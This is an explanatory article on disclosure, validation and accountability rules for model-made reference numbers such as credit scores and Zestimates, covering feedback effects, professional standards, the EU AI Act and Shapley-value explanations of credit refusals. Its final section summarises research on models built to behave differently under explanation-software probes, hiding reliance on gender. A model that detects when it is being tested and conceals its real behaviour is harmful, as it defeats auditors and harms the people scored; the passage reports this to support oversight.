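# Disclosure, testing and accountability rules for AI-generated reference numbers: credit scores, home values, risk ratings and betting odds

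## What a model-made reference number is and why people rely on it

A reference number is a published or supplied figure that people who did not produce it treat as the standard value, price, score or probability. Examples include credit scores, which rank people by how likely they are to fail to repay, the estimated home values on property websites, the fire and flood scores that insurers buy for individual buildings, the grades that rating agencies give to companies and governments that borrow, and the odds that bookmakers post on a match. Private companies produce most of these figures using models, which are formulas or computer programs that turn data about past cases into an estimate for a new one. Some are statistical formulas that date back decades. Others come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts thousands or millions of internal values until its outputs fit past examples.

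Lawmakers and regulators have tried several ways to make such numbers trustworthy. Some rules require a company to disclose that a model produced the number or to give reasons for it. Others require testing, approval before use, registration of the publisher, a way to appeal, or compensation when a wrong number causes harm. Which rules apply depends largely on how the number came to be treated as official.

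### How a number gains official standing

Law and regulation can give a number authority. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, for decades required credit scores from a single model, Classic FICO, an older statistical model. *Credit Scores*, a policy page from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), describes how that changed. A 2018 act of Congress required the agency to set up a process for validating newer models, and a federal regulation (12 CFR Part 1254) now governs that process. In October 2022 the agency approved two newer models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. On September 9, 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened VantageScore 4.0 to every lender they deal with. The target date for broad use of FICO 10T is September 2028, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*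 (Once, 2026).

Institutions can also adopt a number without being required to. FICO says that more than 90% of top lenders use its scores. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37% of the conventional mortgage applications lenders created in its underwriting software in September 2026 included a VantageScore 4.0 score, which is optional.

The Zestimate, an estimate of a home's market value on the US property website Zillow, has neither kind of backing. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* says it is no substitute for an appraisal and that most lenders will use only professional appraisals for loan decisions. People rely on the Zestimate because everyone sees the same figure. Zillow publishes one free for more than 110 million homes, and a seller can assume that the buyer has looked at it too.

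That shared view seems to be a large part of why people rely on it. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, examined 120,482 home sales in the Philadelphia area between 2017 and 2019 and found that sale prices responded to outside shocks to the Zestimate. Buyers and sellers relied on the figure more when their private information made agreement harder, which suggests that it helps them settle on a price as well as informing them about the home. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, point out that the estimate is also free, looks impartial beside an agent who earns a commission, and has low published error rates. People are also not very good at valuing homes themselves. Studies from before pricing algorithms, cited by Malik and Manzoor, put valuation errors at 5% to 16%.

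### How companies produce one

Companies produce all of these numbers in much the same way. A company gathers data on past cases and picks a target, the outcome it wants to predict. It then fits a model to the data, converts the model's output into a score, grade or price, and publishes or sells the result.

Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate* describes how the company estimates home values. Zillow predicts a home's sale price from sales, tax assessments, public records and details such as floor area and location. Until June 2021 it ran separate models for fairly small regions such as counties. One step calculated how local prices had moved, another adjusted old sale prices to match, and a further set of models estimated the adjusted prices. Zillow then moved to a single national neural network that does all of this at once. The network produces a low, a high and a most likely figure,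 and Zillow withholds the estimate when the gap between the low and high figures is too wide. To test a new version, the company trains it on older sales and compares its estimates with later sales, which is called back-testing.

| Reference number | Data | What the model predicts | Published form | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Credit bureaus' records of borrowing and repayment | Whether a person will fall seriously behind on a debt | Three-digit score | Mostly older statistical models; machine learning in parts of some newer ones |
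| Home value, from an automated valuation model (AVM) | Sales, tax records, listings | Sale price | Dollar figure, often with a range | Machine learning at Zillow; older statistical models elsewhere |
| Property risk score | Location, construction, terrain, past or simulated disasters | Chance or size of a loss | Number or class for one building | Older simulations, machine learning, or both |
| Credit rating | Accounts, debts, economic conditions | How likely a borrower is to default | Letter grade | Older statistical models, usually with a committee of analysts deciding |
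| Betting odds | Past results, player and team data, bets already placed | Probability of each outcome | Price that includes the bookmaker's margin | Both kinds, often with human adjustment |

The choices people make at every step change what the number means. Zillow leaves resales of foreclosed homes out of its data because they tend to sell at steep discounts, so the Zestimate stands for the price of a home that sells at full value. The conversion step matters just as much. Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, told Once's publication about borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a gap wide enough to change the fee on the loan. The newer score, VantageScore, is higher in Smith's example, but Ali Ault, a loan originator whom Once also quotes, expects people with long credit histories to do worse on it. These gaps don't prove that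 the models estimate different chances of default for the same person, because each model has its own conversion and the same score can stand for different probabilities. On September 30, 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published changes to their upfront fees that, according to FHFA, align pricing across the two models.

### Who has a stake in the number

The person scored is the borrower, homeowner or company that the number describes. The user is whoever acts on it, such as a lender, insurer, home buyer or bettor. The wider public is affected by the number without having asked for it or acting on it, as when a house sells and the estimates for neighboring homes change. Malik and Manzoor found that when one home sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of roughly 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more. One person can be in more than one of these groups. For example, a homeowner who checks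 the Zestimate before selling is both the person scored and a user.

Rules for reference numbers mostly require disclosure, validation or accountability. Disclosure means telling people that a model produced the number, what data went in, how large its errors are, or why it came out as it did in their case. Validation means testing whether a model does what people use it for, ideally with testers who did not build it. Accountability means that someone identifiable has to answer for the number by correcting it, hearing an appeal or paying for the harm. A company can offer some of these without the others. Zillow discloses a fair amount about its method and back-tests its model, but says it cannot alter the estimate for a particular home by hand. An owner who objects can correct the recorded facts about the house and wait for the next update.

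### Ranking well and stating the right probability

Validation can mean either of two tests, and a model can pass one and fail the other. One test measures ranking power, which is how well a score puts riskier cases above safer ones. The other measures calibration, which is how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones. In a well-calibrated model, events with a stated chance of 10% happen about 10% of the time.

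Suppose a lender scores 3,000 borrowers, sorts them into three equal groups, and waits two years.

| Group | Borrowers | Stated chance of default | Defaults the model implies | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 40 |
| Middle scores | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 100 |
| Low scores | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 200 |

The groups are in the right order, since each defaults more often than the one above it, but every stated probability is half the actual default rate. A common measure of ranking power is how often the score rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting ties as half. Here it is 68%, against 50% for a coin toss. Because the measure depends only on the order, it would still be 68% if the lender divided every stated probability by ten, or if it doubled them all, which would make the model perfectly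 calibrated.

This error doesn't hurt a lender that only turns away the bottom third, but a lender that sets interest rates to cover expected losses has planned for 170 defaults and gets 340. Conversely, a model that gave all 3,000 people an 11.3% chance of default would be right on average but useless for telling them apart.

### A published number that moves the price it estimates

Both tests assume that the outcome would have been the same whatever number the company had published. For home values, that assumption looks false. Zillow says the Zestimate is meant to "track the market, not drive it" and does not influence list prices. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) tested this claim in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* From March 2019 to March 2021, they copied the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks, so they had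 the estimates that were on the screen when owners listed and buyers bid. Their main sample has 38,491 homes that came up for sale.

A simple correlation between estimates and prices would be weak evidence that estimates affect prices, because a good house tends to have a high estimate and a high price anyway. The researchers used three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, when the estimates of most homes jumped for reasons unrelated to the homes themselves. They calculated how much of each estimate came from the way the revised algorithm treated the home's recorded features, such as size, age and heating, and used only that part to measure the effect on prices. This method, called an instrumental-variable design, assumes that buyers and sellers did not change their view of those features in the same way during the same weeks, which seems plausible.

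A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the list price by 0.733%. The effect was 0.579% when the researchers kept only homes listed within about a month of an update, where the assumption is safest. Buyers also responded, but much less. At a given list price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. This last figure is less certain than the others because it is based on 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, since Texas does not require disclosure of sale prices, and because it became smaller and statistically weaker when the researchers left out the June update. All of these results are for the system Zillow ran before its 2021 neural network.

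A high estimate could raise a home's sale price, which could then raise the next estimate. Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes, raised every estimate by 20% on average, and found that prices returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. The errors faded because each step in the chain passed on only part of the error it received, and because the algorithm averages over many homes. Real data from the start of the Covid pandemic were consistent with this, as gaps between zip codes that had received upward and downward shocks closed over time. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) makes the fair objection that the disturbance in the Covid test came from outside the loop between people and the algorithm.

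A reference number's influence can also help people. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a paper in the journal *Marketing Science*, finds that the Zestimate reduces uncertainty and so lets sellers wait for buyers who value the home most. *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes*, from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports gains of 5.94% in buyer surplus (the value to the buyer beyond the price) and 4.36% in seller profit, based on data from 4,027 Pittsburgh properties. Poor neighborhoods gained more, even though estimates there are less accurate, because people there had less information beforehand. These gains are averages from an economic model of the market, and an inaccurate estimate can still hurt an individual owner. A Georgia State University dissertation, *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency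 in the Housing Market*, found that sellers whose Zestimates were too high asked too much, then cut the price by 2% and sold three days later on average. They still got more than sellers of similar homes whose Zestimates were too low.

### Why later prices are a poor check

The natural way to test an estimate is to compare it with the eventual sale price, as Zillow does, but the published estimate has already affected that price. Suppose a house would have sold for $400,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, and the website shows $440,000, which is 10% too high. Malik and Manzoor, who also used Zillow's algorithm updates, found that a $10,000 higher Zestimate adds about $1,500 to the expected sale price. At that rate, the house would sell for $406,000, and the estimate's measured error would be 8.4% instead of 10%.

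The distortion could be much larger. In Fu and colleagues' data, list prices follow estimates closely and sale prices follow list prices almost one for one. If both links were fully causal, the same house would sell for about $427,000 and the recorded error would shrink to 3%. This is an upper-end calculation, because the researchers did not isolate the effect of list prices on sale prices. But the gap between 8.4% and 3% shows how much a measured error rate can depend on a causal effect whose size is unknown.

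Zillow also feeds the list price into its estimate once a home is for sale, which makes it easier for the last estimate to match the sale price. In Austin, about 94% of listed homes sell within 10% of the last Zestimate, compared with about 66% for a hidden version that ignores the listing, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow's price estimates are* (2024). Even the hidden version isn't a fully independent test, because the owner could see the public estimate before choosing a list price.

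Outsiders who want to run their own check also face the problem that the website's chart of a home's past Zestimates may not show what visitors saw at the time. Zillow sometimes recalculates old values after it improves the algorithm. The company says it never lets later sales influence an earlier value, but recalculated values still don't show how the old algorithm performed, so Fu and colleagues had to collect the live pages themselves.

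Malik and Manzoor argue that all this makes the algorithm overconfident. The company calculates the range around each estimate from errors that the estimate itself has helped to shrink. A narrower range leads people to trust the estimate more, which shrinks the measured errors again. In their mathematical model, if nobody intervenes, sale prices end up matching the estimates perfectly while bearing no relation to what buyers would otherwise have paid. This is consistent with the finding that individual errors fade, which their model also allows for, because the spiral is in confidence and reliance across the whole market. The evidence for the spiral is thin. They have measured people's reliance on the estimate and the algorithm's use of new sales, but not the spiral that the two are meant to produce. They note that around the June 2021 update the average displayed range widened from 22.69%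 to 24.66% while the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, as one would expect if the earlier ranges had been too narrow. But the update also introduced a new model with its own way of calculating the range, which might explain the widening just as well.

A clean test would need homes whose buyers and sellers had never seen the estimate. Malik and Manzoor discuss several ways a platform could correct the overconfidence, all of which limit how visible the estimates are to buyers and sellers. They doubt that this would be compatible with how such platforms make money, which includes selling advertising.

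## Duties to say that a model produced the number

The simplest rule for a model-made number requires companies to tell people that a model produced it. A company can comply without changing the model or revealing how it works. The disclosure is more helpful if the company also names the model, describes its data, reports how far off its past estimates were, and says who is responsible for the result.

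A disclosure can name the model, describe its data, state its error and name a responsible person, and each of these helps the reader in a different way. Suppose a website values a house at $400,000 and a lender's appraiser values it at $402,000. If the appraiser relied on the website's model, the second figure does little to confirm the first, but the lender could notice this only if the label named the model. A description of the data would let the owner check whether it included last year's extension. An error figure would show whether the true value is probably within $10,000 of the estimate or probably within $50,000. The name of a responsible person would tell the owner whom to complain to.

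The property profession has written the most explicit disclosure duties, probably because qualified people have traditionally signed valuations and now leave part of the work to software.

### What surveyors must tell their clients

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the rules of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a London-based professional body whose members value and survey property. The standard took effect on March 9, 2026, and binds members and regulated firms in every country, except where it conflicts with local law. RICS considers its standards when judging whether a surveyor acted competently, and expects courts to do the same.

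The duties apply when the output of an AI system has a material impact on the service, such as when the system drafts a significant part of an opinion or summarizes documents the surveyor then relies on. Firms judge for themselves whether the impact is material, and the standard requires them to record their reasoning only if they decide it is. A firm that wrongly decides it has nothing to disclose may therefore have no record of the decision.

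A firm that passes the threshold must tell the client in writing, before using the AI, when it will use it and for what purpose. The contract documents must also cover:

- which parts of the work involve AI
- how the client can contest its use, and how to seek redress
- how the client can opt out, "if at all"
- how far the firm's professional indemnity insurance, which pays for professional mistakes, covers AI, if that information is available

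If a client asks, the firm must also describe the type of system, its basic workings and limitations, the checks the firm made before adopting it, how the firm manages the risks, and what it decided about the reliability of the output.

That last item is the most useful. A named and suitably qualified surveyor must write or supervise a decision on whether the output is fit for its purpose, listing assumptions and concerns, and accept responsibility for using it. If the surveyor concludes that the output is not fit, the firm must tell the client in writing and give reasons.

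A client can therefore learn that a model was involved, roughly what kind it was and who answers for it, but the standard does not require an error figure. Firms must ask software suppliers about the accuracy and diversity of the training data, among other things. If a supplier refuses to answer, the firm can list the missing information as a risk and proceed. Firms must also record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but the requirement allows them to record that no one has.

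The standard is weaker for reference numbers in two ways. Firms that produce outputs in large volumes can check random samples instead of writing a decision on each output. This is sensible for a firm that produces thousands of valuations a day, and the firm remains accountable for every output, but mass-produced figures therefore get the least individual scrutiny. The standard also requires disclosure only to clients, so when a bank orders a valuation, the standard does not require anyone to tell the homeowner.

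### When a model's output counts as a valuation

Professional bodies can also control what people may call the number. The output of an automated valuation model (AVM) does not comply with the Red Book, the RICS rulebook for valuers, unless a valuer has applied professional judgment to it. RICS reproduces this provision in *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025), a page in its online knowledge base. Clients can still ask for a restricted service, which may include a valuation based on an AVM's output.

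The edition of the International Valuation Standards in force since January 31, 2025 takes the same position: no model, including an AVM, can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgment. *Navigating the Rise of AI in Valuation*, a paper from the council that writes the standards (IVSC), argues that AI can support valuers but cannot replace them. It also names model governance and the ability to explain model outputs as areas where the standards may need to go further.

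Under these provisions, a reader who sees the word "valuation" can assume that a person considered the figure, but can't tell how carefully. Neither provision sets a minimum amount of judgment, so a valuer who looks at an AVM's figure for a minute and agrees with it might claim to have applied some. The RICS requirement for a written decision on reliability helps because the valuer has to write down reasons.

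Neither set of standards applies to a company that publishes estimates without calling them valuations. Zillow makes the same distinction by publishing the Zestimate while stating that it is not an appraisal, a statement that has come up in court.

### US appraisers sign for the result

In the United States, appraisers follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), which require a signed certification in every appraisal report. In it, the appraiser declares that the conclusions are their own and names anyone who gave significant help. This naming requirement covers only people, so the appraiser must name a trainee who did much of the analysis but not a computer model that did the same work.

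The Appraisal Standards Board, which writes USPAP, addressed the model's role in Advisory Opinion 41. An advisory opinion explains how existing rules apply and does not add new ones. Hogan (2026), chief appraiser at the valuation company Valligent, reports in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers* that the board has adopted the opinion and retired two older ones, one on AVMs and one on computer-assisted valuation tools. The second draft, dated March 12, 2026, appears in the meeting papers of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026). Hogan's account of the adopted opinion matches the draft's main points, though details may have changed.

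Under the draft, only an appraiser can reach a conclusion, and a tool's output is just information until the appraiser has evaluated it. For that reason, using a tool does not by itself create a duty to disclose it. The appraiser must mention the tool if leaving it out would make the report unclear or misleading. Disclosure "may be needed" when the appraiser cannot fully see how the tool works, as with a proprietary algorithm or generative AI, so that readers can understand how the appraiser used the output. An appraiser who enters data and formulas into a spreadsheet need not mention the spreadsheet.

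The draft is stricter about responsibility. If a flawed output leads to a conclusion that isn't credible, the appraiser is responsible, whether the flaw came from generative AI or a typing error in a spreadsheet. Appraisers must know the tool's purpose, its limitations and, in general terms, how it processes information, but they need not know how to build it. When they rely on its output, they must also keep enough records to show how they used it, which may include their prompts. State regulators can examine those records, but home buyers normally do not see them.

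One example in the draft shows why the choice about disclosure matters. An appraiser may learn that buyers and sellers commonly use a public automated tool to decide on prices, and conclude that the appraisal must use it too to reflect the market. This is reasonable, since Fu and colleagues found that list prices follow the Zestimate. But the appraisal then repeats part of the published estimate, so a lender would be wrong to treat it as an independent check. The test of whether an omission would mislead should catch this case, but the appraiser who chose the tool also has to apply the test.

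The board received 37 letters on its first draft and describes the response as strongly supportive. The passage that drew the most comments said that appraisers must "understand" their tools, and some readers feared this would require an engineer's knowledge. The second draft asks for working knowledge instead, but even that may be hard to get when a vendor keeps its model secret. An advisory opinion can't require the vendor to explain it.

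Some appraisers may disclose more than USPAP requires. The American Society of Appraisers suggests, but does not require, a short statement that AI generated parts of the report and that the appraiser reviewed, edited and accepted all of it.

### Mortgage lenders report to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have both added AI requirements to their terms for lenders, and Freddie Mac did so first. From March 3, 2026, companies that use AI or machine learning to make loans they sell to Freddie Mac must ensure that those systems comply with the law (Hollier, 2025, *Freddie Issues Selling Guide Bulletin on AI Oversight*).

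Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed on April 8. It covers lenders and servicers (the companies that collect payments on existing loans). Both must have written policies on how they develop, use and maintain AI, with an owner who reviews the policies at least once a year, and must hold their vendors to equally protective terms. If Fannie Mae asks, they must promptly disclose the types of AI they use, how and why they use them, and what safeguards they have. The requirements took effect on August 6, according to the law firm Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. On July 1, Fannie Mae issued the same framework to lenders that finance apartment buildings, and its *Selling Policy Communications* lists an October 21 update to the April letter.

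The April letter requires lenders to make disclosures only to Fannie Mae, and only when Fannie Mae asks. It does not require them to tell borrowers anything. This may still be more useful than a notice to the borrower, because Fannie Mae can compare answers across many lenders and refuse to do business with one that gives poor answers. It can also request any other information it requires, which could include error rates. The letter does not define AI or machine learning, so a lender that scores loans with an older statistical model has to decide for itself whether the letter applies.

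### Whether Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers a number

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws because it is not limited to one profession. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since August 2026, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But most reference numbers seem to fall outside the article.

The Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to mark the synthetic audio, images, video or text their systems generate so that software can detect it as artificial. On an ordinary reading, this duty does not cover home values or credit scores. The Act's definition of an AI system supports that reading. Like the international definition that RICS uses, it lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as different kinds of output. The marking duty covers only content, and an estimated price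 or a probability of default is a prediction.

If someone asks a chatbot what an apartment in Lyon is worth and it returns "€310,000", the marking duty applies because the figure is text from a text generator. Oddly, the duty probably doesn't apply if a specialized valuation model returns the same figure. The mark would do little for the chatbot's user, since it is meant for software to read. The provider also has to add it only as far as technically feasible. Text watermarks generally work by favoring some words over others across a long passage, and a single price offers almost no room for that without changing the price. A mark attached to a file is lost when someone copies the figure into an email.

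Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must also design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An owner who types an address into an online valuation tool is arguably interacting with such a system, and this is the closest that Article 50 comes to requiring a notice beside a bare number. The provider could reply that an estimate returned within seconds obviously doesn't come from a human. An estimate that already appears on a listing page involves no interaction.

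Deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, must disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A quarterly report on house prices would probably count as such a matter. If a language model writes the report, the duty applies to the text, including the figures in it. If an analyst writes the report and inserts price estimates from a machine-learning model, AI has produced the numbers but not the text, and the better reading is that the report needs no label. The contrary reading, that printed digits are also text, would require a notice on every table of machine-made forecasts, which seems far from the drafters' concern with synthetic content that people mistake for human or authentic work.

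Even a report written by a language model does not need the label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. But Article 50 does not define how thorough the review must be or require the reviewer to check the figures. An editor who reads the report for sense and publishes it under the company's name arguably meets both conditions without checking any of the estimates. The exception replaces the label with someone who answers for the text, which is fair only if readers can hold that person or company to account. RICS, by contrast, requires both that a surveyor take responsibility for the output and that the firm tell the client about the AI.

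Article 50 also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, because the Act does not treat it as AI. Older statistical models are harder to classify because they learn their weights from data and then apply them as a fixed formula. A credit score for an individual can separately fall under the Act's high-risk duties. No case law settles these points yet because Article 50 is new, so they depend on its wording.

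### What a label without an error figure tells the reader

The rules differ mainly in who is told about the model and when, and none routinely requires an error figure.

| Rule | Who learns that a model was used | When | Error figure required? | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICS standard | The client | In writing, before use | No | The firm, and a named surveyor for individually reviewed outputs |
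| USPAP, second draft of Opinion 41 | Readers of the report, if silence would mislead them | In the report | No | The appraiser who signs |
| Fannie Mae letter, April version | Fannie Mae | On request | Only if Fannie Mae asks for one | The lender or servicer |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The public, for some AI-written text | At first exposure | No | The publisher, if it relies on the human-review exception |

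The main objection to such labels is that they don't show how accurate a number is. Suppose two models each value a house at $400,000 and both figures are labeled "estimated by AI". Half of the first model's estimates fall within 2% of the sale price, and half of the second's fall within 8%, so a typical miss is about $8,000 for the first and $32,000 for the second. If the second estimate came from an older formula that needed no label, the label on the first could even mislead a wary reader into preferring the less accurate estimate.

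Labels also become less informative as AI spreads. The draft of Opinion 41 describes a client who bans AI from an appraisal, although the database of local listings that the appraiser needs may use AI to classify homes. Read strictly, the ban could make the appraisal impossible. Similarly, if a rule required a label whenever AI had processed any of the data, nearly every report would carry one.

People who see a precise figure for a house may assume that someone visited it, and even a bare label can correct that mistake. An owner who knows that the roof leaks, and learns that the estimate came from public records, can work out that it is probably too high. An average error rate would not reveal this, because it describes thousands of other homes. A label can also help people use other protections, since a client who doesn't know that a model was involved has no reason to use the RICS process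 for contesting it. Only experiments can show whether people do act on labels.

The objection therefore seems right about how far to trust a number, but labels still seem useful. A better label would give the error figure and state plainly what nobody checked. But most of the duties described here fall on the surveyor, appraiser or lender, while the company that built the model usually holds the test results. Fannie Mae is better placed than an individual appraiser to get those results, because lenders must hold their vendors to its terms and it can ask for more than the April letter lists.

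## Giving people reasons for their credit score

People who are told that a model produced their credit score still don't know why the score is low. They need to know the reasons so they can spot mistakes in their records and decide what to change before applying again. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when scoring models were simple enough to calculate by hand. Machine learning has made the reasons harder to identify, and lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado have since written their own rules requiring them.

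### Two federal duties after one refusal

Two federal laws apply when a bank refuses a loan because of a credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs the reports and scores that credit bureaus sell. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and its duty to give reasons makes hidden discrimination harder. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, supplies ECOA's details. The bank can meet both duties in one letter, called an adverse action notice, but it has to take four steps:

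1. Under the FCRA, the bank tells the applicant that it used a credit report and which bureau supplied it, so that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors.
2. Also under the FCRA, it discloses the score and the key factors that lowered it, most important first. It lists up to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.
3. Under ECOA, it notifies the applicant of the decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either gives its reasons or explains how to get them.
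4. Also under ECOA, it makes those reasons specific and leaves out no principal reason.

The FCRA duty is broader than ECOA's because it also covers landlords, insurers and employers who act on a credit report. A lender that approves a loan on materially worse terms because of a score must also disclose the score, according to a summary posted by RegAlert.

The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the reasons for a lender's decision. Suppose an applicant scores 700, and the main factor lowering the score is a short credit history. The bank accepts the score but refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low for the amount. A letter that listed only the short history would satisfy the FCRA but mislead the applicant. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of this part of Regulation B, therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy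 ECOA.

Under Regulation B, a lender also can't explain a refusal just by citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender combines a score with a loan officer's judgment, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If it automatically refuses applicants for a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must name that fact.

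Lenders may give as reasons only factors that the system scored, and they must name those factors even when the connection with repayment looks odd, as with the CFPB's example of "age of automobile". But they need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. This is probably the greatest weakness of the US rules for applicants who want to improve their chances next time.

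The reasons listed for a credit score explain the score as the bureau calculated it, so they would not have revealed the faulty calculation when the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders wrong scores in 2022.

### Choosing the reasons

Many lenders use scorecards, an older kind of model that awards points for each factor and adds them up. The CFPB describes two ways to find the reasons to give an applicant. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants, and then name the factors with the largest shortfalls. It may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these.

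The example below uses invented figures and a pass mark of 188.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely approved | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Card balances | 40 | 65 | 25 | 68 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 70 | 50 | None (20 ahead) | 60 | None (10 ahead) |
| Total | 170 | 190 | 20 | 218 | 48 |

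The leading reason for the same applicant's score can change with the comparison group. It is card balances, by 25 points to 15, when the applicant is compared with barely approved applicants, and payment history, by 30 points to 28, when the comparison is with all applicants. Both answers comply with Regulation B.

The comparison with barely approved applicants is more useful here to someone who wants to apply again. The applicant needs 18 more points. Matching that group on card balances would add 25 points, but matching it on payment history would add only 15. A borrower can also pay down balances in months, while a late payment can stay on a US credit report for seven years. The comparison with all applicants may be better for catching errors. Someone who has always paid on time but sees a large gap on payment history should suspect that the bureau has mixed up their file with another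 person's.

A real notice would probably list both factors, because there is room for four. But with a dozen or more factors, the choice of comparison can determine whether one of them appears. The FCRA doesn't specify a comparison for key factors either. It requires lenders to order them by their effect on the score, without specifying what to compare the applicant with.

### Dividing a machine-learning score among its inputs

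Scorecards make this comparison easy because each factor earns its points separately. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input usually depends on the others. The most common way to handle this comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to models, and the accompanying software, SHAP, is now a standard tool.

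The method starts from a baseline, such as a typical approved applicant. It replaces the baseline's inputs with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes each time. Because the change from each input depends on the order of replacement, the method averages it over all possible orders. This average is the input's Shapley value.

Suppose a model predicts these chances of default:

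| Missed payment | High card balances | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% |

The applicant has a missed payment and high balances, and the baseline person has neither. The difference to explain is 20 percentage points. If the missed payment is added first, it accounts for 6 points and the balances for the other 14. If the balances are added first, they account for 4 points and the missed payment for 16. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 11 points for the missed payment and 9 for the balances. Shapley values always add up to the full difference.

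For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the model's prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs have the baseline's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so software either samples them or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

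In a scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the baseline group's average points for it. The two comparisons the CFPB describes are therefore Shapley values with different baselines, and the same choice arises with machine-learning models.

### How baselines and related inputs change the answer

The baseline can matter even more in machine learning than in a scorecard. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant, whose predicted risk is 24%, with someone who has equally high balances but no missed payments, as many barely approved people might. That person's predicted risk is 8%. Balances get a value of zero because they are the same, and the missed payment gets all 16 percentage points of the difference. The notice would then omit high balances, even though paying them down would cut the applicant's predicted risk to 10%.

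Inputs that move together cause a different problem. Suppose a model receives both the share of their card limits that people have used and the number of cards they hold near the limit. The two always rise and fall together in the lender's data, but the model gives weight only to the share used. The applicant's prediction is 20 points above the baseline. SHAP can fill in the missing inputs in either of two ways:

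- The interventional version draws them from the baseline group without regard to the applicant's other inputs. It gives all 20 points to the share used and none to the number of cards.
- The conditional version draws them from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already filled in. Either figure now reveals the other, so each gets 10 points.

Regulation B seems to favor the interventional version, because lenders may name only factors that the system scored, and the number of cards had no effect on the score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar view about lending, using data from the online lender LendingClub. Changing the inputs that the interventional version ranked highest lowered a person's predicted risk more than changing those the other version ranked highest. However, the interventional version fills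 in inputs independently, which creates people who could not exist, such as someone with six cards at the limit and no credit used. The model was not trained on such people, so its predictions for them can be arbitrary.

Related inputs can also hide a reason when the model uses all of them. If three measures of card use are worth 6 points each and missed payments are worth 10, missed payments will lead the list of reasons even though card use accounts for 18 points. The lender can fix this by adding the three values before ranking. That fits the ban on leaving out a principal reason, as long as the lender describes the group precisely enough for the applicant to understand it.

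### What tests of these explanations found

Tests on credit data support limited trust in these explanations. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the US nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, reports tests of commercial and open-source explanation tools on consumer lending models. Some tools reliably identified the inputs that drove a model's predictions, even when the model was complex, but quality varied and no tool was best at every task.

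A lender could also build a model to defeat explanation software. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes models that do this by exploiting the impossible people the software creates to test them. The models discriminated when the input looked like a real person but not when it looked artificial. One model, trained on German credit data, relied on gender, but the software often identified an irrelevant input as the main factor instead. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, a rival method, but it could still be fooled. To rule this out, a regulator needs access to the model as well as the lender's explanations.

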